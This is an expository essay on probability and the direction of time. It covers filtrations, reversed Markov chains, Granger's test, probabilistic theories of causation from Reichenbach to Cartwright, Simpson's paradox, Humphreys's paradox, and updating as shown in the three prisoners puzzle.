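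Doob took up martingales in *Regularity properties of certain families of chance variables* (1940), which cited Ville's thesis. Yor credits Ville with discovering martingales and Doob with developing the theory. Shafer and Vovk credit Doob with the filtration, although Bingham observes that the martingale chapter in Doob's 1953 book uses filtrations throughout without calling them that. Probabilists generally accepted Kolmogorov's framework, enlarged with filtrations, as the foundation of their subject.

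### The order is in the labels

A filtration, unlike the intersection of two events, has a direction because a later collection contains an earlier one and not the reverse, but the modeller chooses the filtration.

Suppose a friend tosses the coin twice in another room and reports the *second* result first. After one report, the listener can tell whether each of four events occurred: the empty set, the whole set, "second toss heads" {HH, TH} and "second toss tails" {HT, TT}. These events replace the second row of the earlier table, and the other rows stay the same. The result is another valid filtration on the same probability space, with every probability unchanged, and the axioms give no basis for choosing between the two.

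In the example, the listener learns the results in the reverse order of the tosses. A filtration describes the order of learning, so when the two orders differ, the modeller has to record the order of the tosses separately, for instance in the subscripts of X₁ and X₂. The modeller also chooses whether the collections grow. Doob's 1953 book also studies reversed martingales, in which the collections shrink as the index rises.

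### A chain run backwards

Markov chains are a good test of whether a long series of dated observations can show which end came first. In a Markov chain, the present state contains all the information about the past that is useful for predicting the future. Meyer gives the example of a pack of cards being shuffled, where somebody who knows the present order of the cards cannot predict later orders any better by knowing the earlier ones.

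A pointer moves among three positions, A, B and C, arranged clockwise around a circle. At each step it moves one place clockwise with probability 0.8 and one place anticlockwise with probability 0.2. It starts at each position with probability 1/3, and because the rule is the same at every position, these probabilities remain 1/3 at every later time.

If the pointer is now at B, the probability that it was at A one step earlier is

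P(X₁ = A | X₂ = B) = (1/3 × 0.8) / (1/3) = 0.8.

When the record is read backwards in time, the pointer therefore moves from B anticlockwise to A with probability 0.8 and clockwise to C with probability 0.2. The reversed record is itself a Markov chain, with the same probabilities of anticlockwise and clockwise steps at every position.

This is a general feature of Markov chains. *Irreversibility and randomness* (2025) notes that the concept of a Markov chain does not depend on the direction of time. *Reversibility and Irreversibility within the Quantum Formalism* derives from Bayes' rule that when the probabilities of the positions stay constant, as they do here, the reversed process keeps the same probabilities.

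The two directions of playback look different. The path A, B, C has probability 1/3 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.213, while its reverse, C, B, A, has probability 1/3 × 0.2 × 0.2, or about 0.013. A long enough recording would clearly show the pointer going mostly clockwise when played one way and mostly anticlockwise when played the other. But the recording could come from a clockwise machine played forwards or an anticlockwise machine played backwards. To tell which, the viewer needs other information, such as how the machine works.

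An uneven start gives a better clue. If the pointer certainly begins at A, the forward rule is still 0.8 and 0.2 at every step, but the backward probabilities change. Wherever the pointer is at time 1, it came from A with probability 1. If it is at A at time 2, it came from B or C with probability 0.5 each. At much later times, the backward probabilities settle close to 0.2 and 0.8. *Information dynamics and the arrow of time* (2021) describes the general contrast between a constant rule along the arrow of time and a varying one against it.

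It is often sensible to guess that the direction with the constant rule is the forward one, but this assumes that the mechanism follows a constant rule. A mechanism whose step probabilities changed with time could produce the same record in the opposite order.

A similar dispute arose in physics. Many people concluded from a 1965 theorem by Satosi Watanabe that no physical theory could specify non-trivial transition probabilities in both directions of time, so any theory with random transitions would have a built-in direction. *On the Time Orientation of Probabilistic Theories* (2024) identifies a flaw in that argument and gives examples of theories with well-defined probabilities in both directions.

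### When order makes no difference

The pointer's results at least let us distinguish the two directions, but the results of some sequences do not. In the 1930s the Italian probabilist Bruno de Finetti developed the theory of exchangeable sequences, in which rearranging the results never changes their joint probability. De Moivre's draws from a heap of 13 cards are exchangeable, since "ace, then two" and "two, then ace" both have probability 1/156.

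An urn named after the mathematician George Pólya is a more surprising case. It starts with one red ball and one black ball. A player draws a ball at random, puts it back and adds another of the same colour, so each draw changes the odds for every later draw. For three draws:

P(red, red, black) = 1/2 × 2/3 × 1/4 = 1/12

P(black, red, red) = 1/2 × 1/3 × 2/4 = 1/12

"Red, black, red" also has probability 1/12. The earlier draws influence the later ones, but someone given the list of colours could not tell whether it was in its original order, reversed or shuffled.

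De Finetti proved that an infinite exchangeable sequence of this kind has the same joint distribution as repeated tosses of a coin with an unknown bias. For Pólya's urn, the matching coin's probability of heads is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. The coin's bias stays fixed, so one toss does not influence the next. An early head only gives the observer evidence that the coin favours heads. Every dated sequence of results has the same probability for the urn as for the coin, but earlier results affect later ones only in the urn. Dates and a complete joint distribution therefore do not determine what influences what.

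### Granger's test

If causes must precede their effects, dates rule out some causal claims. A storm on Tuesday did not make the mercury fall on Monday. But the dates don't show whether the falling mercury caused the storm.

In 1969 the British economist Clive Granger proposed a definition of causation that combines time order with prediction. Under his definition, one series of observations causes another if its past values improve predictions of the other beyond what all other past information in the universe allows. In practice, economists predict a series from its own past and perhaps a few other series, then add the past of the suspected cause and check whether the prediction errors shrink by more than chance would explain.

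In the cellar example, the test correctly detects an influence from storms to floods and none from floods to storms. Without any information about storms, the best forecast is a flood probability of 0.30 every day. If a flood counts as 1 and a dry cellar as 0, the average squared error of this forecast is 0.21. Using yesterday's storm record cuts the error to about 0.10. Knowing whether the cellar flooded yesterday does not help predict whether there will be a storm today.

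Suppose that the barometer gives a day's warning. The mercury falls on 30% of days, and a storm follows the next day with probability 0.80 after a fall and 6/70 otherwise. These figures are the same as in the cellar example, so using the mercury's record also cuts the error in predicting storms from 0.21 to about 0.10. By Granger's test, the mercury would count as a cause of storms, but pushing it down by hand would not bring one.

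The missing variable is air pressure. Suppose it drops on 37.5% of days. On each of those days the mercury falls with probability 0.80 and, independently, a storm follows with probability 0.80. On other days neither happens. These assumptions reproduce the barometer's probabilities exactly. A forecaster with the pressure record can predict storms with an average squared error of 0.06, and adding the mercury's record does not reduce the error. The mercury therefore no longer appears to cause storms, but only because someone knew that pressure mattered and measured it.

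The test can also fail when people anticipate an event. If a caretaker hears the forecast and carries sandbags to the cellar the day before most storms, the sandbags come first and help to predict the storms, so a test that leaves out the forecast would count them as a cause.

The test can also miss a real cause when the observations are too far apart. Suppose storms flood the cellar within an hour, but the station records only whether each day had a storm and whether it had a flood. Yesterday's storm then doesn't help predict today's flood, because one day's weather is independent of the next, so the test would find no influence.

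## Attempts to define causation by probabilities, 1956 to 1985

Like Granger, who tried to derive causation from prediction, several philosophers between 1956 and 1985 tried to define causation in terms of probability. They hoped to improve on David Hume, who in 1748 defined a cause as an object that another always follows. Hume's definition is too strict, because smoking causes lung cancer even though many smokers never develop it. They started from the weaker idea that a cause makes its effect more probable.

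In symbols, A raises the probability of B when P(B|A) is greater than P(B). Raising is mutual, as the barometer has already shown, and the factor is the same both ways:

P(B|A) / P(B) = P(A ∩ B) / (P(A) × P(B)) = P(A|B) / P(A)

Both equalities follow from the definition of conditional probability, and swapping A and B leaves the middle expression unchanged. With the sensitive barometer, falling mercury doubles the probability of a storm, from 0.30 to 0.60, and a storm doubles the probability of falling mercury, from 0.40 to 0.80.

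A definition that stopped there would make every effect a cause of its own cause, and the mercury a cause of the storm. The philosophers had to add something to the definition to solve each problem.

### Reichenbach's common causes

The German philosopher Hans Reichenbach died in 1953 with *The Direction of Time* unfinished, and his wife, Maria Reichenbach, edited it for publication in 1956. According to Hofer-Szabó in *The Reichenbachian Common Cause*, Reichenbach's book tries to define causation in terms of probabilities, and then the order of time in terms of causation.

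Reichenbach began with coincidences. If both lamps in a room go out at once, people look for a blown fuse, because two bulbs rarely burn out at the same moment by chance. His common cause principle generalises this. Suppose that A and B occur together more often than independence would allow, and that neither causes the other. Then there is an earlier event C, a cause of both, that meets four conditions:

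1. P(A ∩ B | C) = P(A|C) × P(B|C)
2. P(A ∩ B | not C) = P(A | not C) × P(B | not C)
3. P(A|C) > P(A | not C)
4. P(B|C) > P(B | not C)

Reichenbach called three events that satisfy these conditions a conjunctive fork. Under the first two conditions, A and B are independent once we know whether C occurred. He called this "screening off". C screens off A from B when P(B | A and C) = P(B | C), so that A adds nothing to a prediction of B that already uses C.

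His own example was a travelling theatre company whose leading lady and leading man tend to fall ill on the same nights because they eat at the same restaurants. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach’s Common Cause Principle* (2020) gives probabilities for this example. The food is tainted on 10% of nights, and each actor has an 80% chance of falling ill on those nights and a 10% chance on other nights. Each is ill on 17% of nights, and both are ill on 7.3%, compared with 2.9% if the illnesses were independent. If the company's manager learns only that the leading lady is ill, the probability that the leading man is ill rises from 17% to about 43%. If the manager already knows that the food was tainted, that probability is 80% whether or not the leading lady is ill.

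Air pressure screens off the mercury from the storm in the same way, so the mercury's record did not help a forecaster who already had the pressure record.

The principle has exceptions, and the most serious come from quantum physics. Physicists can prepare two particles so that measurements of their spin always give opposite results, and no cause that could affect both particles screens off the results for every measurement they could make. The philosopher Nancy Cartwright imagined a more ordinary exception, a factory whose process makes a useful chemical 80% of the time, at random, and releases a pollutant exactly when it makes the chemical. When the process is running, both substances appear together with probability 0.8, but if the process screened them off, that probability would be 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. The philosopher Clark Glymour objected that nobody has found such a factory. His objection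 is fair if the principle is a generalisation about our world, but not if it is part of what "cause" means.

There are also conjunctive forks in which C is not a common cause. Salmon (2010), in *The Causal Structure of the World*, a lecture published after his death, recounts an example by Ellis Crasnow. A business executive usually takes the eight o'clock bus. On the mornings she takes the seven o'clock bus instead, she finds the coffee already made and a colleague waiting. The early bus, the coffee and the colleague form a conjunctive fork, but taking the early bus does not cause the coffee to be made or the colleague to come. An appointment made by telephone the day before explains all three. Salmon concluded that physical processes must link a common cause to its effects, which is more than a condition on probabilities.

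Screening off by itself is easy to arrange. Suppes (1988), in *Probabilistic Causality in Space and Time*, describes a theorem he proved with Mario Zanotti. Whenever several yes-or-no variables have a joint distribution, one can construct a further variable that screens them all off from one another. For the barometer, the new variable could be the name of the day's outcome: "both", "only L", "only S" or "neither". Given the name, it is certain whether L and S occurred, so the first condition holds trivially, but nobody would call the name a cause of the weather.

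### Which way a fork points

Screening off helps with the barometer, but it does not give a direction. Suppose that C screens off A from B. C could be a link in a chain, with A causing C and C causing B, or it could be a common cause of both. The joint probability of all three events factorises as

Chain: P(A) × P(C|A) × P(B|C)

Fork: P(C) × P(A|C) × P(B|C)

The first two factors in each line multiply to P(A ∩ C) by the product rule, so the lines are equal. The equality also holds when C or any other event does not occur, and for a chain that runs from B to A.

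The table of probabilities for the theatre company does not determine which event came first or caused the others. The leading lady might instead fall ill first and contaminate the food, which then sickens the leading man. Suppose she is ill on 17% of nights, and the food is tainted on about 47% of those nights and 2.4% of the others. The leading man falls ill on 80% of nights with tainted food and 10% of nights without it. This chain gives every combination of events the same probability as Reichenbach's fork.

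Unlike a common cause, a common effect usually makes two independent events dependent when we condition on it. Suppose storms hit on 30% of days, a pipe bursts on 10% of days, the two are independent, and either one floods the cellar. The cellar then floods on 37% of days. Given a flood, the probability of a storm is 0.30 / 0.37, or about 0.81. Given a flood and a burst pipe, it falls back to 0.30, because the pipe alone would have flooded the cellar.

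| Arrangement | A and B, before we know about C | A and B, once we know about C |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A causes C, C causes B | Dependent | Independent |
| B causes C, C causes A | Dependent | Independent |
| C causes A and B | Dependent | Independent |
| A and B each cause C | Independent | Dependent |

Reichenbach wrongly thought that common effects usually satisfy the four conditions too, so he did not rely on the contrast in the last row. Instead, he looked at both sides of a fork. If an event C satisfies the conditions with A and B, and no event on the other side of A and B in time does, the fork is open on that other side, and he defined C as earlier than A and B. He held that the world contains many forks open towards the future and few or none open towards the past, and he compared this asymmetry to the second law of thermodynamics, by which disorder grows in one direction of time.

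Salmon illustrates what an open fork rules out with a man who throws two dice, where a double six will pay for his mother's life-saving operation. The operation would be a common effect of the two sixes, but it doesn't make them turn up together more often than they would by chance. Reichenbach held that coincidences can be explained by their common causes but not by their common effects.

That may well be true of our world, but it does not follow from the axioms of probability, which allow a universe in which all the open forks, or half of them, face the other way. Glymour, in *As Time Goes By*, calls the extra assumption a "No Fatalism" principle, because it forbids explaining an association by something that happens later.

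The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports another objection to the proposal, which Frank Arntzenius made in 1990. In the deterministic physics that Reichenbach used for thermodynamics, C leads to a later state, D, after A and B have happened, and D has the same probabilities as C. D therefore satisfies the four conditions as well as C does, and the fork closes. It is hard to find a principle that always excludes D and never excludes C, even if one argues that D is too scattered a collection of microscopic arrangements to count as an event.

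Glymour's own criticism concerns common effects. He proves that if an effect has only two values and depends on each of two independent causes, the causes cannot also be independent given the effect. The flooded cellar is therefore typical, and Reichenbach had the matter nearly backwards. In Glymour's view, it is the statistics of common effects that can reveal a causal order. Later work on causal graphs took up this idea.

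### Good and Suppes

The British statistician I. J. Good published a theory of probabilistic causation in 1961 and 1962. He measured the tendency of A to cause B by the logarithm of

P(not B | not A) / P(not B | A),

with both probabilities taken relative to the laws of nature and the state of the world just before A. The logarithm is positive when A makes B harder to avoid. Take the cellar from the discussion of Granger's test, which floods with probability 0.80 after a storm and 6/70 otherwise. Leaving the background aside, the chance of no flood is about 0.91 without a storm and 0.20 with one, so the ratio is about 4.6.

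Without its clause about the background, Good's ratio would not distinguish cause from effect in the example of floods and storms. Each has probability 0.30, so exchanging them in the formula gives 4.6 again, and the flood would have the same tendency to cause the storm as the storm has to cause the flood. The clause brings in time with the words "just before A". Salmon reviewed the theory in 1980 and admired its mathematics, but judged it irreparably flawed.

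Patrick Suppes, a philosopher at Stanford, gave a simpler definition in 1970. In the version that the Stanford Encyclopedia sets out, and which it also attributes to Reichenbach, C is a cause of E if and only if:

1. C occurs before E;
2. P(E|C) is greater than P(E | not C);
3. no event that occurs before C, or at the same time as C, screens off E from C.

Suppes called an event that passes the first two tests a prima facie cause, and the third test removes the spurious ones. The mercury passes the first two and fails the third, because the air pressure drops first. The third test has to ignore events between C and E, since these often screen off genuine causes. If unprotected sex causes AIDS only through HIV infection, then among people who already have HIV, how they caught it makes no difference to their risk of AIDS.

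Without the dates, Suppes's definition cannot distinguish cause from effect. The second condition is symmetric, as the calculation at the start of this section shows. Screening off is symmetric too, because P(A ∩ B | C) = P(A|C) × P(B|C) stays the same when A and B are swapped. All the asymmetry between cause and effect therefore comes from the temporal order that Suppes assumed in the first and third conditions, not from the probabilities.

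Reichenbach's definition also contains the word "later", but Salmon points out that Reichenbach wanted a causal theory of time and so could not take dates for granted. He had to derive "earlier" and "later" from open forks before he could use them to define causes, so his definition, unlike Suppes's, depends on the forks.

The third condition also creates a problem if the world is deterministic. Some description of the distant past then guarantees E, and given that description, C cannot make E any more probable. Taken literally, the definition leaves E without any causes. A user has to restrict which earlier events count, and the probabilities do not determine how.

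Other critics attacked the second condition. Deborah Rosen, a student of Suppes, described a golfer who slices the ball, which hits a tree and bounces into the hole. The slice made a hole-in-one less likely, yet caused it. In another example, an assassin gives a king a weak poison with a 30% chance of killing him, and he dies. If she hadn't, her associate would have used one with a 70% chance. Her act lowered the king's risk of death, but it still killed him. Salmon thought such cases were common, since people often succeed by the less promising of two methods. He again required physical processes to connect cause and effect. Others concluded that raising probability matters for general claims, such as "smoking causes cancer", and that causation on a single occasion needs a different theory.

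### Simpson's paradox

A difficulty specific to general claims is that a cause can appear to lower the probability of its effect in a whole population while raising it in every part of that population. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox, after a 1951 paper by Edward Simpson, although George Udny Yule had discussed it decades earlier.

The best-known medical figures come from a British comparison of treatments for kidney stones, published in 1986. Treatment A was open surgery, and treatment B removed the stone through a small puncture. The table gives the number of successes.

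| | Treatment A | Treatment B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Small stones | 81 of 87 (93%) | 234 of 270 (87%) |
| Large stones | 192 of 263 (73%) | 55 of 80 (69%) |
| All patients | 273 of 350 (78%) | 289 of 350 (83%) |

Treatment A did better than treatment B for both small and large stones, but worse overall. This happened because large stones are harder to treat, and three quarters of the patients who had treatment A had large stones, compared with fewer than a quarter of those who had treatment B.

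A patient choosing a treatment should look at the first two rows. The size of the stone was settled before treatment and affected both the doctors' choice and the result. To get a single fair figure for each treatment, one can apply its two success rates to the same mixture of patients. Of all 700 patients, 51% had small stones, which gives

A: 0.51 × 0.931 + 0.49 × 0.730 = 0.83

B: 0.51 × 0.867 + 0.49 × 0.688 = 0.78

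This assumes that size was the only relevant difference between the two groups of patients.

The same numbers could come from a different study, in which A and B are drugs that shrink stones. A coin toss decides which drug each patient takes, and "small" and "large" describe the stones as measured a week later. Drug B leaves 270 of its 350 patients with small stones, and drug A only 87. Comparing patients whose stones ended up the same size would now be a mistake, because it ignores the main benefit of drug B. The bottom row gives the right comparison, and the patient should choose B.

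The two stories have the same probabilities but lead to opposite decisions. The decision depends on whether the third factor was present before the treatment or resulted from it, which the table does not show.

Dates would settle the choice in this example, but they don't always. Cartwright (1979), in *Causal Laws and Effective Strategies*, discusses admissions to Berkeley's graduate school, where a smaller proportion of women than of men got in. When Bickel, Hammel and O'Connell divided the applicants by department, the difference largely disappeared, because women tended to apply to departments that rejected most of their applicants. This seemed to clear the university of discrimination. Cartwright then supposes that the difference had disappeared when applicants were divided by roller-skating skill. Hardly anyone would accept that as a defence, although people learn to skate before they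 apply. The choice of department counts because we already believe that applying to a crowded department causes rejection.

Holding a result of the treatment fixed is sometimes correct, depending on the causal question. In an example by Germund Hesslow, contraceptive pills increase the risk of blood clots directly, but they also prevent pregnancy, which increases the risk more. For many women, the pill therefore lowers the risk overall. Comparing women who are alike in whether they become pregnant isolates the pill's direct harm, while comparing women regardless of pregnancy measures its overall effect.

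### Cartwright's causal premises

Cartwright drew a general principle from Simpson's paradox: C causes E if and only if C raises the probability of E under every combination of the other causal factors for E, leaving out any that C itself brings about. If smokers exercise more than non-smokers, for instance, they may have less heart disease overall, and the harm of smoking appears only when one compares smokers with non-smokers separately among people who exercise and people who don't.

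Causes appear on both sides of the principle. To discover whether smoking causes heart disease, one must already know that exercise prevents it. Leaving out a causal factor can hide a real cause, but so can dividing the population by an irrelevant factor, so dividing by every factor does not solve the problem. Cartwright concluded that causal laws cannot be reduced to laws of association, her term for laws about how often things go together, and ten years later she summarized this as "no causes in, no causes out". Two worlds could have all the same laws of association but different causal laws.

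Cartwright also argued that nobody can do without causal laws. She gave the example of a letter from TIAA, an insurance company for college teachers. TIAA's policyholders lived longer than other people with life insurance, but the company admitted in the letter that buying a policy would not lengthen anyone's life. Giving up smoking, by contrast, would do so. Cartwright held that the difference between a strategy that works and one that does not is an objective fact, and that laws of association are too weak to account for it.

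Unlike Suppes's definition, Cartwright's principle does not mention time. She expected it to distinguish cause from effect anyway, since the other causes of E differ from the other causes of C, so the two directions require different comparisons. It does not always do so. Suppose that conception is a matter of chance even when all its causes are present. Birth requires conception, so a later birth raises the probability that conception occurred, whichever other causes of conception were present. Cartwright's principle would therefore make birth a cause of conception, as Wayne Davis and Ellery Eells later showed.

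### Hopes for a reduction

Cartwright conceded that some patterns of probability are compatible with only one set of causal laws. Philosophers who still hoped to reduce causation to probability built on such cases. Papineau (2025), in *Causal inference and the metaphysics of causation*, lists Wolfgang Spohn, Glymour and his own earlier work among the attempts to do so without appeal to time. They argued that if an omitted common cause makes a correlation misleading, adding more variables will eventually reveal the mistake. The true causal order is then the one that remains as more variables are added, and it can be defined without naming the causes in advance.

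Papineau gives one explicit definition of this kind: A causes B if and only if A is correlated with B, everything correlated with A is also correlated with B, and something correlated with B is not correlated with A. In the flooded cellar example, burst pipes are correlated with floods but not with storms, while everything correlated with storms, such as falling mercury, is also correlated with floods. The definition therefore correctly implies that storms cause floods and not the reverse, without using the times of the events.

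This is the best answer to Cartwright because it extracts a direction from probabilities, but it requires assumptions about the world. Every quantity must have some independent source of variation, such as burst pipes for floods. Two quantities must also be correlated if and only if they are causally connected. This second assumption fails when two influences cancel exactly, as the pill's two effects on blood clots might, because the quantities are then causally connected but uncorrelated.

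Papineau once supported the project but now rejects it. Water levels in Venice and bread prices in London have both risen since 1800, so they are correlated, but neither causes the other and they need not have a common cause. Correlations between distant particles raise the same problem. One possible reply to the first example is that two rising trends do not give a genuine probability for any particular date. But if the link between correlation and causation can ever fail, it cannot define causation, though researchers may still find it a useful working assumption.

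Followers of Hume could also dispute Cartwright's claim that effective strategies require something stronger than regularities. Hoefer's *Humean Effective Strategies* (2003) defends a Humean view of objective probabilities against her argument.

### Humphreys's paradox

Reichenbach and Suppes tried to define causation in terms of probabilities. In the 1950s, Karl Popper instead suggested that probabilities are physical tendencies, or propensities, of a set-up to produce outcomes. For example, a radioactive atom has a certain propensity to decay within the next hour. If Popper was right, probability already includes a causal direction.

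In 1985 the philosopher Paul Humphreys argued that propensities cannot be probabilities. A person exposed to influenza has some propensity to catch it. Bayes's theorem turns the probability of influenza given exposure into the probability of exposure given influenza. That second probability makes sense as a measure of evidence but is odd as a physical tendency, because the illness would need a tendency to produce an exposure that has already happened.

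Humphreys made the conflict exact with a photon and a half-silvered mirror, which lets some photons through and reflects others. Let I be the event that the photon reaches the mirror and T the later event that it passes through. He used letters for the values, but numbers make the argument easier to follow. Before the photon leaves its source:

- the propensity for I is 0.8;
- the propensity for T given I is 0.5;
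- the propensity for T given not I is 0, since a photon that misses the mirror cannot pass through it.

Humphreys added the principle that nothing later can alter the propensity of an earlier event. The propensity for I given T is therefore still 0.8. But Bayes's theorem gives

P(I|T) = (0.8 × 0.5) / (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0) = 1.

The same quantity cannot be both 0.8 and 1.

Humphreys considers two alternatives to that principle in *Some Considerations on Conditional Chances*, his later survey of the replies. The first is that a later event has no influence on an earlier one, so the propensity for I given T is 0. This also contradicts the value of 1 given by Bayes's theorem. The second is that the earlier event has either happened or not by the time of the later one, so the backward propensity must be 0 or 1. This agrees with Bayes's theorem for I given T, but not for I given that the photon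 does *not* pass through, where the theorem gives 0.4 / 0.6, or two thirds.

Christopher McCurdy replied in *Humphrey's paradox and the interpretation of inverse conditional propensities* (1996) that the value 0.8 is wrong. The apparatus is built so that it cannot produce a transmitted photon without also producing one that reaches the mirror, so the propensity for I given T is 1, as Bayes's theorem requires. David Miller had a similar view. He treated every propensity as a property of the world as it is at the start. The propensity for I given T is then how strongly that world tends to develop into one where I happens, given that it develops into one where T happens, so nothing has to act backwards in time.

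Humphreys answered with the example of a radioactive source inside an imperfect detector. He argued that the emission of a particle is pure chance, so its propensity cannot depend on whether the detector later registers the particle. This is unlikely to persuade Miller or McCurdy, who do not think the conditional propensity measures an influence of the later event. Humphreys's stronger answer is that their reply keeps the rules of probability by giving up the causal direction that made conditional propensities attractive. On their reading, the initial set-up has a propensity to produce each combination of outcomes, and a conditional propensity is just a ratio of two of these. The ratio does not measure any influence of the event after the word "given" on the other event, even when the "given" event comes first and is a cause.

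Donald Gillies preferred to treat propensities as tendencies to produce frequencies in a long series of repetitions. He applied this to an example from John Earman and Salmon, in which one machine makes 800 frisbees a day, 1% of them defective, and another makes 200, 2% of them defective. On an average day the first machine makes 8 defective frisbees and the second makes 4, so the probability that a defective frisbee came from the first is 2/3. Gillies takes this to mean that if one picks a frisbee every day and counts only the days when it is defective, the first machine will have made it about two thirds of the time. This interpretation is clear and consistent, but, as Humphreys objects, the probability now depends on which days one counts, and propensities were supposed to make probabilities independent of such choices.

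One can also accept the argument and keep propensities. *Propensities and pragmatism* traces the paradox to the assumption that propensities are probabilities, and returns to the American philosopher Charles Peirce's idea that a chance set-up has dispositions distinct from the probabilities. Humphreys himself concluded that standard probability theory is not a universal theory of chance.

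## Conditional probability as a rule for learning, 1957 to 2021

Humphreys's paradox arises when P(B|A) stands for a physical tendency. Statisticians more often treat P(B|A) as the probability that a person should assign to B after learning A. Philosophers call this rule conditionalization, and statisticians usually call it updating. Unlike the definition of conditional probability, the rule involves time, because the person has one set of probabilities before learning A and another afterward.

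### Old and new probabilities

In the original barometer table, P(S|L) is 0.80 whether or not anyone looks at the barometer. Suppose the station's observer looks, sees that the mercury has fallen, and raises the probability of a storm from 0.30 to 0.80. There are now two probability measures, P before the observation and P* after it. Each must satisfy Kolmogorov's axioms, but no axiom links one to the other.

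Loschi, Iglesias and Wechsler (2006), in *Unpredictability, Probability Updating and the Three Prisoners Paradox*, set out what the link requires, using a theorem from the American philosopher Richard Jeffrey. If P(E) is above zero, then P*(B) = P(B|E) for every event B exactly when:

1. P*(E) = 1;
2. P*(B|E) = P(B|E) for every event B.

The first condition means that the observer has become certain of E, so P*(B) equals P*(B|E). The second condition makes P*(B|E) equal to the old P(B|E), but it can easily fail. An observer who sees the fallen mercury and also notices a crack in the glass is certain of L, but no longer thinks that L makes a storm 80% probable. *Fine-Grained Evidence* (Yablo 2026) develops a different rule for cases like this, in which people learn that something is true and at the same time change their minds about what made it true.

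A rule for learning must also specify when the new probabilities apply. Meacham (2015), in *Understanding Conditionalization*, considers a rule that people revise their probabilities as soon as they can after evidence arrives. Suppose the observer hears about the mercury at noon and about the wind at half past twelve, but cannot revise anything until one o'clock. The rule then requires two sets of probabilities for one o'clock, one conditional on the mercury and one on the wind, and these usually conflict. Meacham prefers a rule under which the new probabilities apply from the moment the evidence arrives, and accepts that this is an ideal people cannot achieve.

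### How a ratio became an action

Early textbooks had similar ratios that did not involve learning. In his 2021 history of updating, Shafer describes the "relative probability" in Sylvestre-François Lacroix's 1816 French textbook. Two dice can total 7 in six ways and 4 in three ways, so the probability of 7 relative to 4 is 6/9, or 2/3. This ratio compares the two totals without anyone learning anything about the roll.

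Hausdorff, who introduced the subscript notation in 1901, treated every ordinary probability as relative to a person's current knowledge, F, and gave three examples of how that knowledge might change. The person might learn which of several possible objective probabilities was correct, discover that there were more possibilities than F allowed, or find out that F was false. Conditioning handles only the first case, because it can remove possible outcomes but cannot add any.

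The earliest example Shafer has found of conditioning as something a person *does* to probabilities is in a 1957 report on learning theory by William Estes and Patrick Suppes. They wrote that an experimenter "may conditionalize the probabilities of reinforcement upon preceding events" as he pleases. In *A Linear Learning Model for a Continuum of Responses*, Suppes describes experiments of this kind, in which the subject responds on each trial and a reinforcing event then indicates the correct response. Estes and Suppes were discussing how to design an experiment, not how to revise an opinion, but they had turned "conditional" into a verb. "Update" seems to have entered this context only in the late 1970s.

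Shafer connects the new vocabulary with the post-war habit of starting from a single probability measure, since people need a measure before they can think of changing it. His own 1976 book stated in full the rule that a person who learns A changes the probability of B from P(B) to P(B|A), whatever order the events happened in. Unlike de Moivre's calculation, this rule applies to any event a person may hear about.

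### The three prisoners

A well-known puzzle shows what can go wrong. Art, Bob and Carl are in prison awaiting execution, and the governor has pardoned one of them. Each has a 1/3 chance of having been pardoned. Art asks the jailer, who knows the governor's choice, to name one of the other two who will die, and the jailer names Bob.

Art conditions on the event "Bob will die". Only he and Carl are left, so his chance of a pardon seems to have risen to 1/2. But the same reasoning would have given 1/2 if the jailer had named Carl, so Art could apparently have improved his chances just by asking.

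The mistake is to leave out how the jailer chooses a name. If Bob has the pardon, the jailer has to name Carl, and if Carl has it, the jailer has to name Bob. If Art has it, the jailer can name either man. Let q be the probability that the jailer then names Bob. The larger model has these probabilities:

| Who has the pardon | Jailer names Bob | Jailer names Carl |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Art | q/3 | (1 − q)/3 |
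| Bob | 0 | 1/3 |
| Carl | 1/3 | 0 |

Once the jailer has named Bob, Art's chance of having the pardon is

(q/3) / (q/3 + 1/3) = q / (1 + q).

If the jailer tosses a fair coin when free to choose, q is 1/2 and Art's chance stays at 1/3. If the jailer always names Bob when possible, q is 1 and Art's chance rises to 1/2. If the jailer names Bob only when there is no other choice, q is 0, so hearing Bob's name means that Carl has the pardon and Art's chance is 0.

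Art cannot gain on average by asking. When q is 1, for instance, the jailer names Bob with probability 2/3, which raises Art's chance to 1/2, and names Carl with probability 1/3, which reduces it to 0. The average is 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/3.

The original model, with three outcomes of probability 1/3 each, is compatible with every value of q. Art's new probability depends on the protocol, which specifies in advance what he may learn at each step, and the original model does not include one. His first calculation would have been correct if he had asked "Will Bob die?" and the jailer had truthfully answered yes. His chance would then have risen to 1/2, because a jailer answering that question has no choice of names.

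Loschi and colleagues defend the answer of 1/2 for a prisoner who had not planned to ask and receives the news unexpectedly. That prisoner's model has only three outcomes, and conditioning within it does give 1/2. But the model omits the jailer's choice, which can affect the answer. A jailer who volunteers a name may still have decided never to reveal the prisoner's own fate, in which case the name is no better evidence than if the prisoner had asked.

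### Shafer's demand for a protocol

In a 1985 article, Shafer argued that updating on an event is legitimate only if a protocol has already specified that event as something the person might learn. In 2021 he repeated the argument, supported it by counting, and added that by a protocol he meant what probabilists call a filtration.

Suppose the observer will record, on each of three days, whether there was a storm. There are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible histories. An event is any set of histories, so there are 2⁸ = 256 events. The tree of what the observer may learn has far fewer positions: one at the start, two after the first day and four after the second, or 7 in all. (Counting the eight end points, where nothing remains to be learned, gives 15.)

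Each position corresponds to one event, such as "storm on the first day, none on the second", but no position corresponds to "exactly one storm in the three days", so the observer will never know only that. With ten days there are 1,023 positions before the end, while the number of events has 309 digits. Shafer concludes that it is an illusion to think we have a method for updating on any event. De Moivre's betting argument works only at the positions in the tree.

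Bayesians, who treat probabilities as degrees of belief and revise them by conditioning, commonly reply that people should condition on *everything* they have learned, including the fact that they learned it. They say the paradox disappears if Art conditions on "the jailer named Bob" instead of "Bob will die". Shafer accepts the calculation but replies that it requires every outcome in the model to specify what the person will and will not learn at each time, so the Bayesian has assumed a protocol without mentioning it. He argues that once this requirement is explicit, it is obvious that people often cannot meet it.

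Art may be one of those people. In *Response to the Discussion of Belief Functions* (1992), Shafer holds that a prisoner with no idea how the jailer would choose cannot make a good Bayesian argument. A Bayesian might answer that Art needs only an average value for q. If he sees no reason to expect a preference for Bob over Carl, the average is 1/2 and his chance remains 1/3. This gives Art a usable number, but it comes from his judgement about jailers. Ruobin Gong and Xiao-Li Meng's paper, which Shafer was discussing in 2021, takes a third approach and allows some events to have only upper and lower probabilities. If q may be anything from 0 to 1, Art's chance is exactly 1/3 at first and somewhere between 0 and 1/2 after he hears either name.

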